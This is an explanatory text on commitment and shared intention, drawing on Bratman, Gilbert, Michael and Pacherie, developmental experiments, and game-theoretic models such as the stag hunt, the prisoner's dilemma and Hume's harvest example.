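In the second row, Ben's sister is an audience. Ben has a reason to paint the kitchen because she may tease him if it's still unpainted on Sunday, but he doesn't owe it to her. In the third row, Anna is a recipient, so she can hold him responsible. His promise to Anna is private if only the two of them know about it and public if his sister also hears it.

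Unlike the exchange of painting for bicycle repairs, the joint commitment has a shared goal. Either the painting or the repairs could get done without the other, but the house will be ready for guests only if Ben and Anna both do their part.

### Bratman and Gilbert on shared intention

Two people who deliberately carry a table together have what philosophers call a shared intention. Philosophers disagree about which kind of commitment this involves.

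Bratman, a philosopher of action, starts with the intentions of a single person. Michael's *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* explains Bratman's view with the example of Frank, who would be equally happy to go to the cinema or the theatre. Once Frank decides on the cinema, he can work out which metro line to take. If he reopened the choice as soon as he had to pick a line, deciding would have been pointless. An intention already commits its holder to some extent, because it resists reconsideration. It shouldn't rule out reconsideration entirely, since Frank may well think again if the line to the cinema is closed. Michael notes that Bratman offers no principles for telling when to persist and when to reconsider.

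Bratman builds shared intention out of intentions like Frank's. Ben intends that he and Anna carry the table to the kitchen, partly because Anna intends it too, and she has matching intentions. Their more detailed plans must be compatible, so if he wants to go through the hall and she wants to go through the garden, they have to settle on one route. They must also support each other and adjust to what the other does. Neither has to promise anything. In the terms of the report's table, Ben and Anna have made interdependent public commitments to themselves.

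Gilbert thinks that acting together involves more than this. From the way people talk about it, she derives three conditions that an account of shared intention should meet:

1. The obligation criterion: the participants owe it to each other to do their part. Each can demand this of the others and rebuke them if they fail, and this standing comes from the joint activity itself.
2. The concurrence criterion: unless they have some special understanding, nobody can change the plan, cancel it or leave without everyone's agreement.
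3. The disjunction criterion: a shared intention can exist even if the participants no longer have matching personal intentions.

The third condition is the most surprising. Suppose two people set out to walk to the top of a hill, and halfway up each gives up on reaching it without telling the other. Gilbert holds that they still share the intention to reach the top. Michael and Pacherie treat this as a special case of the second condition, because people can't agree to drop a plan until they know what the others intend.

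Gilbert explains a shared intention as a joint commitment to intend something "as a body", which means acting as far as possible like a single agent with that intention. Each person openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and the commitment exists once this is common knowledge among them. They create it together, as what Gilbert calls a plural subject, so they can only end it together. This notion is stronger than the joint commitment in the table, which consists of two promises and a shared goal, because Gilbert denies that a joint commitment is a sum of personal ones.

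She also denies that the resulting obligations are moral. On her view, two burglars who have agreed to rob a house owe each other help, even though morality forbids the robbery. Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these are typically the familiar moral ones that come from promising, giving assurances or letting someone rely on you. He expects them to arise when the shared activity is permissible, but he does not think shared intention requires them.

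Suppose Anna and Ben sing a duet after telling each other that either may stop at any moment. On Bratman's account, they are clearly singing together without an obligation to continue. Gilbert can reply that they have a special understanding about stopping, which her second condition allows for, and that each still owes it to the other to sing the right part until one of them stops. This is hard to settle by asking what seems natural to say, because Bratman and Gilbert disagree about that too.

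### What other people think

In another of Gilbert's examples, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. Ned realises on the way that he can't manage it and decides to go only halfway, but doesn't tell Olive yet. They meet Pam, and Olive tells her that their intention is to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive is right, but Bratman thinks the shared intention ended when Ned changed his mind.

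In *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, Michael and Butterfill (2022) put such cases to non-philosophers. In their first experiment, 92 participants each read one of three stories. In the first, Ned and Olive still had their plan to hike to the top. In the second, both had secretly decided not to go to the top. In the third, they had never had a joint plan. Olive set out alone, saw Ned hiking ahead of her and later gave up on reaching the top. Each story ended with Olive telling Pam that "our intention" was to hike to the top. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that her statement was accurate, and that she and Ned had a commitment and an obligation to get there.

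A second experiment, with 91 people, replaced Olive's words with "We will walk to the top of the hill". A third, with 63 people, used a tennis match, which neither player could continue alone. Roz and Dan had agreed to play five sets, and in one version both privately decided to stop after two.

| Story and question | Plan intact | Both secretly gave up | No joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, "our intention": is the statement accurate? | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
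| Hill, "our intention": is there a commitment? | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| Hill, "we will": is the statement accurate? | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Hill, "we will": is there a commitment? | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Tennis: is the statement accurate? | 3.88 | 3.47 | not tested |
| Tennis: is there a commitment? | 3.70 | 2.83 | not tested |

If Gilbert is right, the first two columns should be about the same. But in the hill stories, participants treated two people who had secretly given up much like two people who had never had a shared plan. In the tennis results, the small difference on the first question could easily be due to chance, but participants again saw less commitment when both players had decided to stop. Ratings of obligation did not differ between the versions of any story, perhaps because the word sounds too strong for a casual walk.

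These results matter for Gilbert because she claims that people who share an intention understand the obligations it brings. But the results are not decisive. Olive no longer intended to reach the top when she spoke to Pam, so some participants may have rated her statement lower because it was insincere. Michael and Butterfill also point out that both hikers had changed their minds. Gilbert could be wrong about this case and still be right that Ned can't end the plan by himself. The experiments therefore count mainly against the third condition.

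Other experiments bear on the second condition. Michael and Butterfill describe work by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar suggesting that people feel obliged to tell a partner that they are leaving, but not to ask permission. The philosopher Guido Löhr objects that the questions were worded differently. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar asked whether someone "should" give notice but whether they "have to" ask permission, and people can think they should do something without thinking they have to.

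### The strict sense and the sense of commitment

Much of this debate takes for granted what *The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) calls commitment in the strict sense. Ben is committed to Anna in this sense if he is obliged to her to do something because he assured her that he would, and she acknowledged his assurance under conditions of common knowledge. Common knowledge means, roughly, that both know about the assurance and the acknowledgement, both know that the other knows, and so on. If Ben gives his assurance in a note that Anna never finds, he is not committed to her in this sense.

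The assurance need not contain the word "promise". A "yes" or a nod can be enough if the context makes it obvious that Ben is taking on an obligation. Bangerter, Genty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Every product needs a process* that people can also appear to agree to something without committing to it. For example, one person says "let's do lunch sometime" and the other answers "yes, let's", though neither expects lunch.

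The strict sense explains why a commitment is owed to someone in particular. Ben ought to pay his taxes and rescue drowning children whether or not he has said he will, but he ought to paint the kitchen because he told Anna he would. The strict sense explains much less about what people feel. Feelings of commitment vary in strength, while an assurance has either been given or not, and people sometimes feel committed without having assured anyone of anything.

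Michael and colleagues therefore define a sense of commitment, which can arise in situations that meet two conditions:

1. One agent wants some outcome, or is acting or intends to act to bring it about.
2. A contribution from a second agent is crucial to that outcome.

The first agent has a sense that the second is committed to the extent that the first expects the second's contribution because these conditions hold. The second has a sense of being committed to the extent that they are motivated to contribute by the belief that the first expects it. For example, Carla runs for a lift as the doors close, and Victor is standing inside next to the button. Without either of them speaking, she may expect him to hold the doors simply because she needs him to, and he may press the button because he thinks she expects it. One of them can also have the sense of commitment without the other, as when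 Carla assumes that Victor will help but he is looking at his phone.

### Hard cases

Gilbert describes two factory workers, Polly and Pam, who always smoke and chat together during their break but have never agreed to. One day Polly doesn't come. The next day she apologises and says she was ill, and Pam says she had wondered what happened. Gilbert thinks that by this point they are jointly committed to meeting, because each has now openly shown that she is ready to keep up the practice. But Polly presumably felt even before they spoke that she owed Pam an explanation, and the sense of commitment applies to this earlier stage too.

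Commitment can also vary in strength. Polly would probably feel more committed after three years of shared breaks than after three weeks. She would probably also feel more committed if Pam had stopped bringing a lighter because they always used Polly's, or if Pam had to climb five flights of stairs to meet her. Michael reports that he and his colleagues asked people to imagine being Pam. The longer the two had been meeting and the more effort Pam had made, the more annoyed participants expected to be and the more they thought Polly should apologise.

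A dog can make someone feel committed too. Sam picks up a ball while tidying the living room, and his dog Woofer bounds over, ready to play. Sam didn't intend to play fetch, but he may now feel that he has to throw the ball. He has given no assurance, so he has no commitment in the strict sense. But he has a sense of being committed if Woofer's apparent expectation moves him to play, and he would probably feel it more strongly if he had waved the ball about first.

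Habits are harder to classify. Suppose Ben walks past a neighbour's window at eight every morning, and the neighbour sets her clock by him. Her goal depends on his walk, so the situation meets both conditions. But neither has a sense of commitment, because she expects him only because he always comes, not because she needs him to, and he doesn't know that she is watching. If Ben found out and walked in the rain to avoid disappointing her, he would have a sense of commitment, although he still wouldn't owe her the walk.

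The definition is hard to apply to this case. Michael and colleagues say that repetition strengthens the sense of commitment by raising expectations, but three years of shared breaks would also lead Pam to expect Polly out of habit. The definition counts only the part of her expectation that comes from needing Polly's company, which would be hard to measure separately. Annoyance may be a better guide to commitment, because Ben's neighbour would be puzzled if he didn't appear but would have little reason to resent it.

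A threat doesn't create a commitment in the strict sense. Suppose Ben warns Anna that he will drop his end of the table if she turns towards the study. He has said openly what he will do, and she has heard him. But if she turns and he holds on, she has no complaint, because he doesn't owe it to her to drop the table. There is no sense of commitment either, since dropping it would serve none of her goals. Bangerter and colleagues mention threats alongside promises as ways of creating joint commitments, which fits a broader use of the word.

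Game theorists use "commitment" in a sense that includes threats. For the economist Thomas Schelling, people commit themselves when they give up options, or make those options less attractive to themselves, in order to influence what someone else does. Michael recounts Schelling-style examples such as the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who pulls off the steering wheel and holds it out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it can't retreat.

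The burnt bridge keeps the army from retreating, but the soldiers don't owe it to the enemy to stay. If they found boats and escaped across the river, the enemy could not accuse them of breaking their word. The enemy may be sure that they will fight, but not because it needs them to, so this isn't a sense of commitment either. Ben, by contrast, owes it to Anna to go to the kitchen because he promised her he would, but he can still turn towards the study.

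A contract with a fine combines the two, since it creates an obligation and makes breaking it expensive. In one of Schelling's examples, a kidnapper would release his hostage if he could be sure that the hostage wouldn't testify. The hostage can promise to keep quiet, but once free he would have no obvious reason to keep his promise. A contract wouldn't help, because the kidnapper couldn't realistically ask a court to enforce it. The hostage can solve the problem by confessing to a crime of his own and giving the kidnapper evidence of it, so that testifying would be dangerous for both of them.

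### When children understand commitments

If commitment in the strict sense requires a grasp of obligation and common knowledge, very young children may not understand it. But they do object when a partner quits. In *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees*, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) had 16 children aged 18 months and 16 aged 24 months do four tasks with an adult, such as pulling at both ends of a long tube to get a toy out, or bouncing a block on a small trampoline. At set points the adult stopped for 15 seconds and just looked at the child.

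All the children tried at least once to get the adult to rejoin, for example by pointing at the apparatus or pushing it towards him. Nine of the younger children and 14 of the older ones spent most of at least one interruption doing so. Warneken and colleagues suggest that the children were trying to restore a shared goal. But every task needed two people, so a child who only wanted the toy or the game to continue would also have had reason to call the adult back. Warneken and colleagues did not compare this with how children behaved towards an adult who had never joined in.

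In 2009, Gräfenhain and colleagues compared how children aged two and three reacted when an experimenter abruptly stopped playing with them. In one condition she had first made an explicit commitment to play together, and in the other she had simply joined in. The three-year-olds protested more when she had made a commitment, but the two-year-olds did not. In a second experiment, the researchers tempted the children to leave the game for something more attractive. Children who had made a commitment were less likely to go, and those who did go were more likely to take their leave, look back nervously or return.

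Two points complicate this apparent evidence that children grasp commitments at about three. First, as Michael and Székely note in *The Developmental Origins of Commitment*, the two-year-olds protested in both conditions about as much as the three-year-olds did after a commitment. The three-year-olds differed by protesting less when there was no commitment. Michael and Székely infer that small children expect help with their goals by default, and gradually learn when they are not entitled to it. Second, Kanngiesser (2017) points out that the children in the commitment condition had both agreed to play and played collaboratively, while those in the comparison condition had played individually without an agreement, so either the agreement or the collaboration could explain the difference.

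When researchers ask children to judge someone's behaviour, the understanding seems to come much later. In a 1988 study by Mant and Perner, which Michael and Székely also discuss, children aged five to ten heard about Peter and Fiona, who talk about going swimming. In one story they agree to meet. In the other they don't, because Fiona thinks her parents won't let her go, but in the end they do. Peter stays at home in both stories, and Fiona ends up alone and disappointed. Only the oldest group, with an average age of nine and a half, thought Peter was naughtier when he had broken an agreement. Of the 46 six-year-olds, 22 called him naughty in both stories.

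The later age may partly reflect the task, since judging a character in a story, who has made someone sad either way, is probably harder than reacting to a partner who has just walked off. *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role* reports a study in which 144 three-year-olds agreed in pairs to play a game, which then went wrong in one of three ways. If the partner deliberately stopped playing properly, the children protested and later told tales. If the partner didn't seem to know how to play, they taught the partner, and if the apparatus broke, they blamed the apparatus. So they were not just frustrated that the game had stopped. But all the pairs had made an agreement, so the study can't show whether the children felt justified in protesting because of the agreement.

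A better test of the strict sense is whether children understand that a recipient can release someone from a commitment. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), in *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, had children agree to play a game with a puppet, which later stopped playing. Sometimes the puppet first asked permission, and the children gave it. Bangerter and colleagues report that children from the age of three protest when a partner leaves abruptly but not when the partner asks permission. This suggests that three-year-olds understand something of how agreements end, although a child who has agreed to let the puppet leave also no longer expects it to stay, which could itself explain the lack of protest.

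## How commitments make conduct predictable, and when that leads to cooperation

Suppose Ben promises Anna on Monday that he will help her paint the kitchen on Saturday. By Saturday he may be tired, or friends may have invited him to the beach. If he keeps his promises, Anna can predict what he will do from what he said, without having to guess what he will want that day.

Michael and Pacherie examine an argument that starts from this difference. It runs roughly as follows:

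1. What people want often changes between the time they make a plan and the time they have to carry it out.
2. Someone who keeps a commitment does what they committed to even if they have come to want something else.
3. Other people who expect this can plan around what that person will do.
4. Many joint actions are worth attempting only if each participant can count on the other's part.
5. So commitments lead people to attempt joint actions that they would otherwise avoid.

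On the first two premises, Michael adds that choosing a goal doesn't make every step towards it more appealing than the alternatives. Someone who has decided to get fit still has to leave a warm bed to go jogging. He thinks the main function of commitment is to protect long-term goals from passing impulses, such as the urge to stay in bed. People can ignore a distraction, stop themselves from acting on it, or change how they feel about it. They can also avoid encountering it, for instance by arranging an appointment straight after a lecture so they don't linger near the cake.

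*Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the third premise with a choice between two dinner companions, one who promises to be there and one who says it will depend on how much they want dinner and how much they hate the traffic. The first is preferable because the promise makes their attendance easier to predict. Commitments can even make the distant future easier to predict than the near future, since a person with no plans for next week may already have decided to travel to the next Olympics.

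Much of economic life depends on people keeping their commitments. In Michael's examples, a taxi driver takes passengers across town before they pay, and a builder works all month before being paid. The argument assumes that people keep their commitments and that others believe they will, although Ben may have nothing to gain from painting once he is offered a day at the beach.

### What a partner can be unsure of

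Michael and Pacherie sort the doubts that stop people from acting together into three kinds, and illustrate them with a walking tour of Scotland.

Motivational uncertainty is doubt about whether the other person wants the same thing and will go on wanting it. Anna won't set out with Ben if she fears that he will change his mind after a few days and leave her alone on Rannoch Moor. Instrumental uncertainty is doubt about how to reach the goal. Even if Ben stays keen, they may not know which month to choose, how many miles a day they can manage over moorland, or who should book the rooms. Common ground uncertainty is doubt about how much of this they both know, and know that the other knows. Anna and Ben may each have heard from a friend that the other wants to go in May, but neither will buy a ticket while unsure whether the other has heard the same about them.

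A single commitment can reduce all three. If Ben tells Anna that he will come in May and book the rooms, she has reason to think he will come even if his enthusiasm fades. She also knows what he is leaving to her, such as the train tickets. And because he tells her face to face, each knows that the other knows what he has committed to.

A vaguer commitment makes less of a person's conduct predictable. If Ben had only said that he would go walking with Anna this year, she might have stopped worrying about whether he wanted to, but they would still have had to agree on the month, the route and the rooms. Agreeing on a route, however, is of little use if she suspects that he will go home on the third day.

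No commitment removes all doubt, because Ben may still break his leg. Michael and Pacherie point out that people can act together without certainty, as long as their doubts are small enough that the expected benefits of acting together outweigh what they would lose if the attempt failed. In the stag hunt, we can calculate how small the doubts must be.

### When a promise changes the best choice

If Ben joins Anna with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p to her on average, and she should do it only if p is above 0.75.

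Suppose Ben feels like hunting stag on six mornings out of ten. Without a promise, p is 0.6, so hunting stag is worth 2.4 to Anna, and she hunts hare. Now Ben promises to hunt stag tomorrow, and Anna knows from experience that he keeps nine promises out of ten. This raises p to 0.9 and the value of hunting stag to 3.6, so she hunts stag.

Ben's promise changes Anna's choice because it raises p above 0.75. If he were less reliable and his promise raised p only to 0.7, hunting stag would be worth 2.8, so she could predict him somewhat better but would still hunt hare. If p had already been 0.8, she would have hunted stag without a promise. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If a stag were worth 10 to each of them, the threshold would fall to 0.3, and Anna would hunt stag even if Ben's choice depended on his mood. If a hare were worth 3.8, the threshold would rise to 0.95, and she would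 hunt hare even if he promised to hunt stag.

Ben faces the same calculation about Anna, so it helps if she answers that she will be there. Once each believes the other is more than 75% likely to be there, each does best by keeping their word.

With these payoffs Ben also has no motive to deceive Anna, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. That would change if he could catch more hares while she waited for the stag. He would then want her to hunt stag whether or not he meant to join her, so his promise would be weaker evidence of what he would do.

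### Why certainty isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise that makes Ben more predictable only strengthens Anna's temptation to defect, because she gains more by defecting when she is surer that he will cooperate. If he cooperates with probability q, she gets 3q on average by cooperating and 1 + 4q by defecting, so defecting gets her 1 + q more. That difference is 1.6 if q is 0.6, 1.9 if q is 0.9, and 2 if she is certain he will cooperate.

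Michael and Pacherie say that people can solve both games more easily if they have reliable expectations about each other. For the prisoner's dilemma, this is true only if something else changes too.

One possibility is to change the payoffs. Suppose Anna and Ben sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays a fine. Anna's payoffs are then:

| Anna's choice | If Ben cooperates | If Ben defects |
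|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no fine | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, fine of 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Defect, fine of 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Any fine above 2 makes cooperating better for Anna whatever Ben does. With a fine of 1.5, she does better by defecting if Ben cooperates and by cooperating if he defects, so she should defect whenever she thinks he is more likely than not to cooperate. Ben could therefore lead her to defect by convincing her that he is trustworthy.

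The fine has to apply to both players. If only Anna had to pay it, she would cooperate and Ben would defect, leaving her with 0 instead of the 1 she could have had without the contract. The fine also has to be larger if defectors sometimes go unpunished. If a court catches only half of them, the fine must be above 4 for the average penalty to exceed 2. When both players face a large enough penalty, they both cooperate and neither pays the fine.

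Michael and Pacherie suggest that the prospect of guilt or shame can alter a person's payoffs in the same way as a contract. If Anna would give up more than 2 to avoid the guilt of breaking her word, her promise to cooperate has the same effect as the fine.

The players could also make their cooperation conditional. If Anna and Ben could each commit to cooperating only if the other does, neither could gain by exploiting the other. They would be choosing between payoffs of 3 each and 1 each. But each would need a way to find out what the other was going to do, and players who choose once and simultaneously don't have one.

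### Keeping to a goal in front of other people

The argument's second premise was that people keep a commitment when something better comes along. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues tested whether people do this even when nobody has asked them to commit, and whether it matters who else is there.

In four experiments, each with 50 young adults, participants moved a marker across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two destinations equally far from the start. The experimenters asked them to get there quickly and in as few steps as possible, and paid a bonus for doing so. They warned participants that the marker had a 10% chance at each step of drifting into a neighbouring square, but never mentioned intentions or commitments.

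In the first nine rounds, the drifts were random. In the tenth, the computer waited until the marker first moved towards one destination and away from the other, then pushed it so that the other destination was closer. Someone who cared only about taking the fewest steps would have switched destinations.

The four experiments differed in the company that participants had:

- In the first, they played alone in a private room.
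- In the second, they received their instructions in pairs and then went to separate rooms, with a long cable connecting their computers. Each thought that the second marker on the screen belonged to the other participant, but an AI agent controlled it and took no account of what the human did.
- In the third, two people really did play on the same grid, sitting on opposite sides of a large table.
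- In the fourth, participants played alone while someone sat diagonally behind them reading a book, supposedly in case the computer needed attention.

When there were two markers, the experimenters explained that the players could not affect each other's rewards and were free to choose the same destination.

| Company | Kept to the original goal after the push | Average extra steps in that round | Average extra steps in the first nine rounds |
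|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 56% | 1.24 | 0.51 |
| An AI agent that participants took for a person | 88% | 1.88 | 1.67 |
| Another player | 92% | 2.48 | 1.00 |
| Someone reading | 86% | 1.88 | 0.53 |

Even when they were alone, more than half of the participants kept to a destination that had become the worse choice. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because they ended up at the worse destination in only 1.8% of the nine earlier rounds. In company, nearly everyone kept to their goal. The three kinds of company had similar effects, since the difference between 92% and 86% in groups of 50 is only three people. A stranger reading a book was therefore enough to produce most of the increase. The stranger is unlikely to have done this by distracting participants, because the stranger's presence made almost no difference to the ordinary rounds.

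The participants believed they were playing beside a human, so the 88% figure is not evidence about how people behave towards machines.

People also chose their goals with the other player in mind, although they did not need to. They went to a different destination from the AI agent in 70.2% of rounds, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had ignored it. Pairs of human players went to different destinations in 66% of rounds. When the AI agent showed its goal first, participants avoided its destination 71% of the time. When participants showed their goal first, the figure was 55%, close to chance, but this happened in only 29 of the 500 rounds.

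Cheng and colleagues think that people treat a destination as belonging to whoever first visibly sets out for it, much as drivers leave a parking space to someone already approaching it. They contrast this with *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 American case in which Post chased a fox and Pierson killed it. The court awarded the fox to Pierson, but their participants acted more as though Post had been in the right. Children may do the same. In early results from Cheng, Main and colleagues' (2025) *Spontaneous social coordination through visually grounded theory-of-mind in children's and adults' decision-making*, five- to seven-year-olds preferred a different goal from the other player's if they had not revealed theirs first.

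The timing of the choices complicates the link between commitment and predictability. Cheng and colleagues used inverse planning to work out how soon an observer could have told where each participant was going. Participants took longer to reveal their goal when another player was present. The delay lasted for most of the route with a human player, was shorter with the AI agent, and did not occur with the reader. Another player's presence thus made participants harder to predict before they settled on a goal, but easier to predict afterwards. Cheng and colleagues suggest that each player was waiting to see what the other would do.

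These experiments can't show that commitment leads to cooperation, because one player's payoff didn't depend on what the other did, as it does in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody gave or relied on an assurance either, and participants were at most keeping a commitment to themselves. The results support the second premise, that people stick to a course of action when their options change, and suggest that they do so more when others are around. They also give some support to the third premise, because participants used the other player's evident goal when choosing their own.

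But keeping to the goal made participants take extra steps and benefited neither player. It is also unclear whether people would keep to a goal as firmly if they had more to lose than a step or two. A version of the game in which one destination gave a reward only if both players reached it would be closer to a stag hunt, because a player who switched away from it would deprive the other of the reward.

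The experiments also do not settle why another person's presence matters. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the presence of any other person reminds people of a general norm against giving up, and that they judge their own behaviour by it. But participants may have worried about what that particular person would think of them. To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to vary whether the person reading could see the screen.

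### Whether commitments are superfluous

People can become predictable to each other in many ways without promising anything. When they sit side by side in rocking chairs, they tend to fall into the same rhythm, even when experimenters have given the chairs different natural speeds. They follow each other's gaze, exaggerate their movements as a signal, and rely on routines like the waiter's. *How coordination emerges during real-time social interaction* (Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization, 2025) reports that people who meet in a narrow doorway or reach for the same object continuously negotiate how far to cooperate or compete, often without noticing.

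An experiment in *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?* shows that predictability can help people act together even without commitment. An elastic band connected each participant to a partner who was working with the researchers, and the two had to hit a series of targets at the same moment. Participants aimed less accurately when the partner's pulls on the band varied widely in an unpredictable order, but wide variation in a predictable order did not reduce their accuracy.

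Michael and Pacherie ask why anyone should bother with commitments if all these processes already reduce uncertainty. The same question arises about motivation. People readily identify with a group, even one experimenters formed by tossing a coin. The economist Michael Bacharach argued that people who identify with a group choose what is best for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players' payoffs add up to 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Someone who cares about the total will therefore cooperate whatever the other player does, without a promise or a fine.

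Michael and Pacherie reply that commitments reduce uncertainty partly by triggering these other processes. If nobody expects anything of Ben, he can create an expectation by announcing that he will come, since everyone knows that people will be annoyed if he doesn't and that he would rather not annoy them. A commitment can also draw attention to an expectation that already exists. In a 2006 study by Dana and colleagues, participants could divide ten dollars between themselves and a stranger however they liked, or leave with nine. Many left, although they could have stayed and kept all ten. They did not leave when the stranger knew nothing about the game. They apparently found it uncomfortable to disappoint someone who might be expecting a share.

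Commitments also lead people to watch each other. If Phil and Susan agree to keep the house tidy, Phil may start to notice what Susan does, perhaps hoping that she has become as lazy as he has. This attention sets off the automatic kinds of coordination. Coordination can also lead to commitments, because two people who already move in step and share routines may be sure enough of each other to make commitments and believe them. Guilt, loyalty and concern for reputation lead people to keep most of their commitments, so others come to trust commitments in general, without asking each time why a particular person would keep a particular commitment.

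This reply is plausible, but parts of it are untested. Michael and Pacherie knew of no direct evidence that people become more confident of someone's help once that person knows they expect it. They proposed to test this with a game like Dana's, in which the stranger is offered a small sum to leave. They predicted that more strangers would refuse the offer if the person dividing the money knew about it.

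The stag hunt suggests a simpler answer to the objection, which is that several weak reasons for confidence can add up. Suppose Anna starts with p at 0.6, and a few pleasant mornings of walking in step with Ben raise it to 0.7, but she still hunts hare. If a half-hearted promise from him then adds another 0.1, she hunts stag. Neither the walks nor the promise would have been enough alone.

Many of the other processes also work only while people are together. If Anna and Ben fall into the same rhythm on Monday, she learns little about whether he will turn up on Saturday. A routine can last for years, but people have no routine for something they have never done together. Commitments should therefore matter most when people plan something new some time in advance.

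It is harder to say whether coordination replaces commitment or produces it. In *Observing joint action*, Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016) showed people two agents working together and asked whether, and for how long, the agents would resist a tempting alternative. Observers were more likely to expect the agents to resist when their contributions were tightly linked than when each worked independently. Close coordination made the agents look more committed, but observers' expectations are not evidence of what the agents would have done. A defender of the objection could conclude that coordination makes promises unnecessary, but the result also fits Michael and Pacherie's view that coordination prepares people to rely on each other's commitments.

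Some kinds of coordination depend on predictability. When two people sit side by side and each presses a key for a different shape, they tend to respond more slowly if their own shape appears on their partner's side of the screen, apparently because they keep the partner's task in mind. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* (van der Weiden, Porcu and Liepelt, 2022) found that this effect was weaker when the partner's actions were unpredictable. If coordination more generally depends on predictability, partners may need a source of predictability other than coordination itself to get started, and a commitment might be one.

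### When keeping to a plan costs too much

The participants who kept to their goal took more steps than they needed to. If commitments make people predictable by making them stubborn, the lost efficiency may outweigh the benefits of predictability.

Bratman left open when a person should stick to an intention and when to reconsider it. Michael proposes that someone who learns something new should begin to reconsider, estimate how likely a full review is to change the decision, and keep reconsidering only while a change seems likely enough. In his example, Roger, a birdwatcher, is lost in the woods at dusk and has decided to build a shelter from branches. If he thinks of making a tent out of his spare clothes, he should probably keep building, because it would take time to find out whether that would work. If he sees an empty hut on the hillside, he should go there at once.

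According to Michael, people should be slower to reconsider a goal when they are under time pressure, the stakes are low, the task needs constant attention, or they are confident in their original choice. They should also be slower if they have built further plans on the goal or if other people are relying on it.

That last circumstance separates a useful commitment from stubbornness. Suppose that on the morning of the hunt Ben finds hares worth 4.5 to him. If he switches, he gains 0.5, but Anna is already waiting for the stag and gets nothing instead of 4. If he can warn her in time, she can hunt hare too and loses only 1, though together they are still slightly worse off. If the hares were worth 6 to him and he could warn her, it would be better to drop the plan, because he could give her 1.5 of his catch and each would have 4.5, more than their share of the stag. Whether he should persist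 thus depends on what Anna has already done because of his promise, and on whether he can still reach her.

The effort Ben himself has already put in is a weaker reason to continue. Roger may feel that it would be a shame to abandon a half-built frame, even after finding branches that would give him a better one just as quickly. Economists call this the sunk cost fallacy. Michael thinks the tendency may still be a useful rule of thumb, because it keeps people at a task when they are merely bored with it or would otherwise waste time on doubtful alternatives. It doesn't help Roger when he can already see the better branches.

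Commitments can make people predictable without being unbreakable. Cheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that someone who makes a commitment and later gives it up for a good reason is different from someone who never made one. But for Anna to plan around Ben's promise, she needs some idea of what he would count as a good reason. Michael makes a similar point about Polly and Pam, the workers who always take their break together. If they disagree about what excuses missing it, one of them is likely to be disappointed. If Anna thinks three days of rain are part of any walk across Rannoch Moor and Ben thinks they are grounds for going home, his promise will mislead her even though he intends to keep it.

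## Why people keep commitments and believe those of others

Even if Anna and Ben agree on what would excuse breaking a promise, Ben may break one without an excuse. David Hume illustrated this danger in 1740 with a story about two farmers, which Michael and Pacherie retell. Suppose the farmers are Anna and Ben. His corn ripens in August and hers in September, and neither can harvest a whole crop alone. Each gains 3 from being helped and loses 2 by helping, so if they help each other, each has a net gain of 1.

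If Anna helps Ben in August, his corn will be in his barn by September. Helping her would then lower his payoff by 2, so he would stay at home. Anna foresees this and doesn't help him, and both lose part of their crop. A promise from Ben in July to return the favour doesn't obviously help, because he will face the same choice with the same payoffs in September. Players in the prisoner's dilemma choose at the same time, whereas Ben will know whether Anna has cooperated before he chooses. Even if she has, he still gains by letting her down.

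Michael and Pacherie call this the credibility problem. A promise makes Ben more predictable to Anna only if she believes he will keep it, and she has little reason to believe this unless he will have a motive to. She doesn't need to be certain. If she thinks he will return her help with probability p, helping him is worth 3p − 2 to her on average, so she should help if p is above 2/3.

### What rationality and obligation leave open

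On Bratman's account, a rational person doesn't reopen a settled intention without good reason. But Ben seems to have a good reason to reopen his in September, since he has nothing left to gain from Anna. Bratman allows that it can be rational to stick to an intention out of habit, as long as the habit is reasonable. Michael and Pacherie reply that this covers only minor changes, such as a stiff back on the morning of the harvest. It also doesn't explain why a promise to Anna should bind Ben more strongly than a private resolution. And Bratman's norms apply only if Ben formed the intention in the first place. In July he gains by making Anna think he intends to help her, even if he has no such intention.

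Gilbert would say that Ben's joint commitment with Anna obliges him to help, and that people tend to do what they are obliged to do. Michael and Pacherie object that she doesn't explain this tendency. Her account may still be right about what a shared intention is, but Anna wants to know what will motivate Ben to help in September. Fernandez-Castro and Pacherie (2021), in *Joint actions, commitments and the need to belong*, accept that norms may motivate people to some extent, but doubt that norms alone can explain why people keep their commitments.

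### Penalties and reputation

*Promises and expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017) lists three reasons people keep a promise: a third party may enforce it, breaking it may damage their reputation and so reduce their future gains, and they may feel morally bound by it.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, a contract with a large enough fine would solve the farmers' problem, but only if a court could tell whether Ben had broken it. If Ben works slowly and part of the crop rots, he can blame the rain. Economists call this hidden action. Contracts are also too much trouble for most everyday commitments. As Michael and Pacherie point out, people don't usually sign one before going for a walk together.

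Reputation can motivate Ben to keep his word without a contract. Suppose that if he lets Anna down, she will never help him again. He saves 2 this September but loses 1 in every later year in which they would have helped each other. If the probability that they will still be neighbours for another harvest is always d, he can expect d/(1 − d) further harvests with her. His expected loss is greater than 2 if d is above 2/3, so he should then keep his word. He has even more reason to do so if other neighbours would hear that he had let her down.

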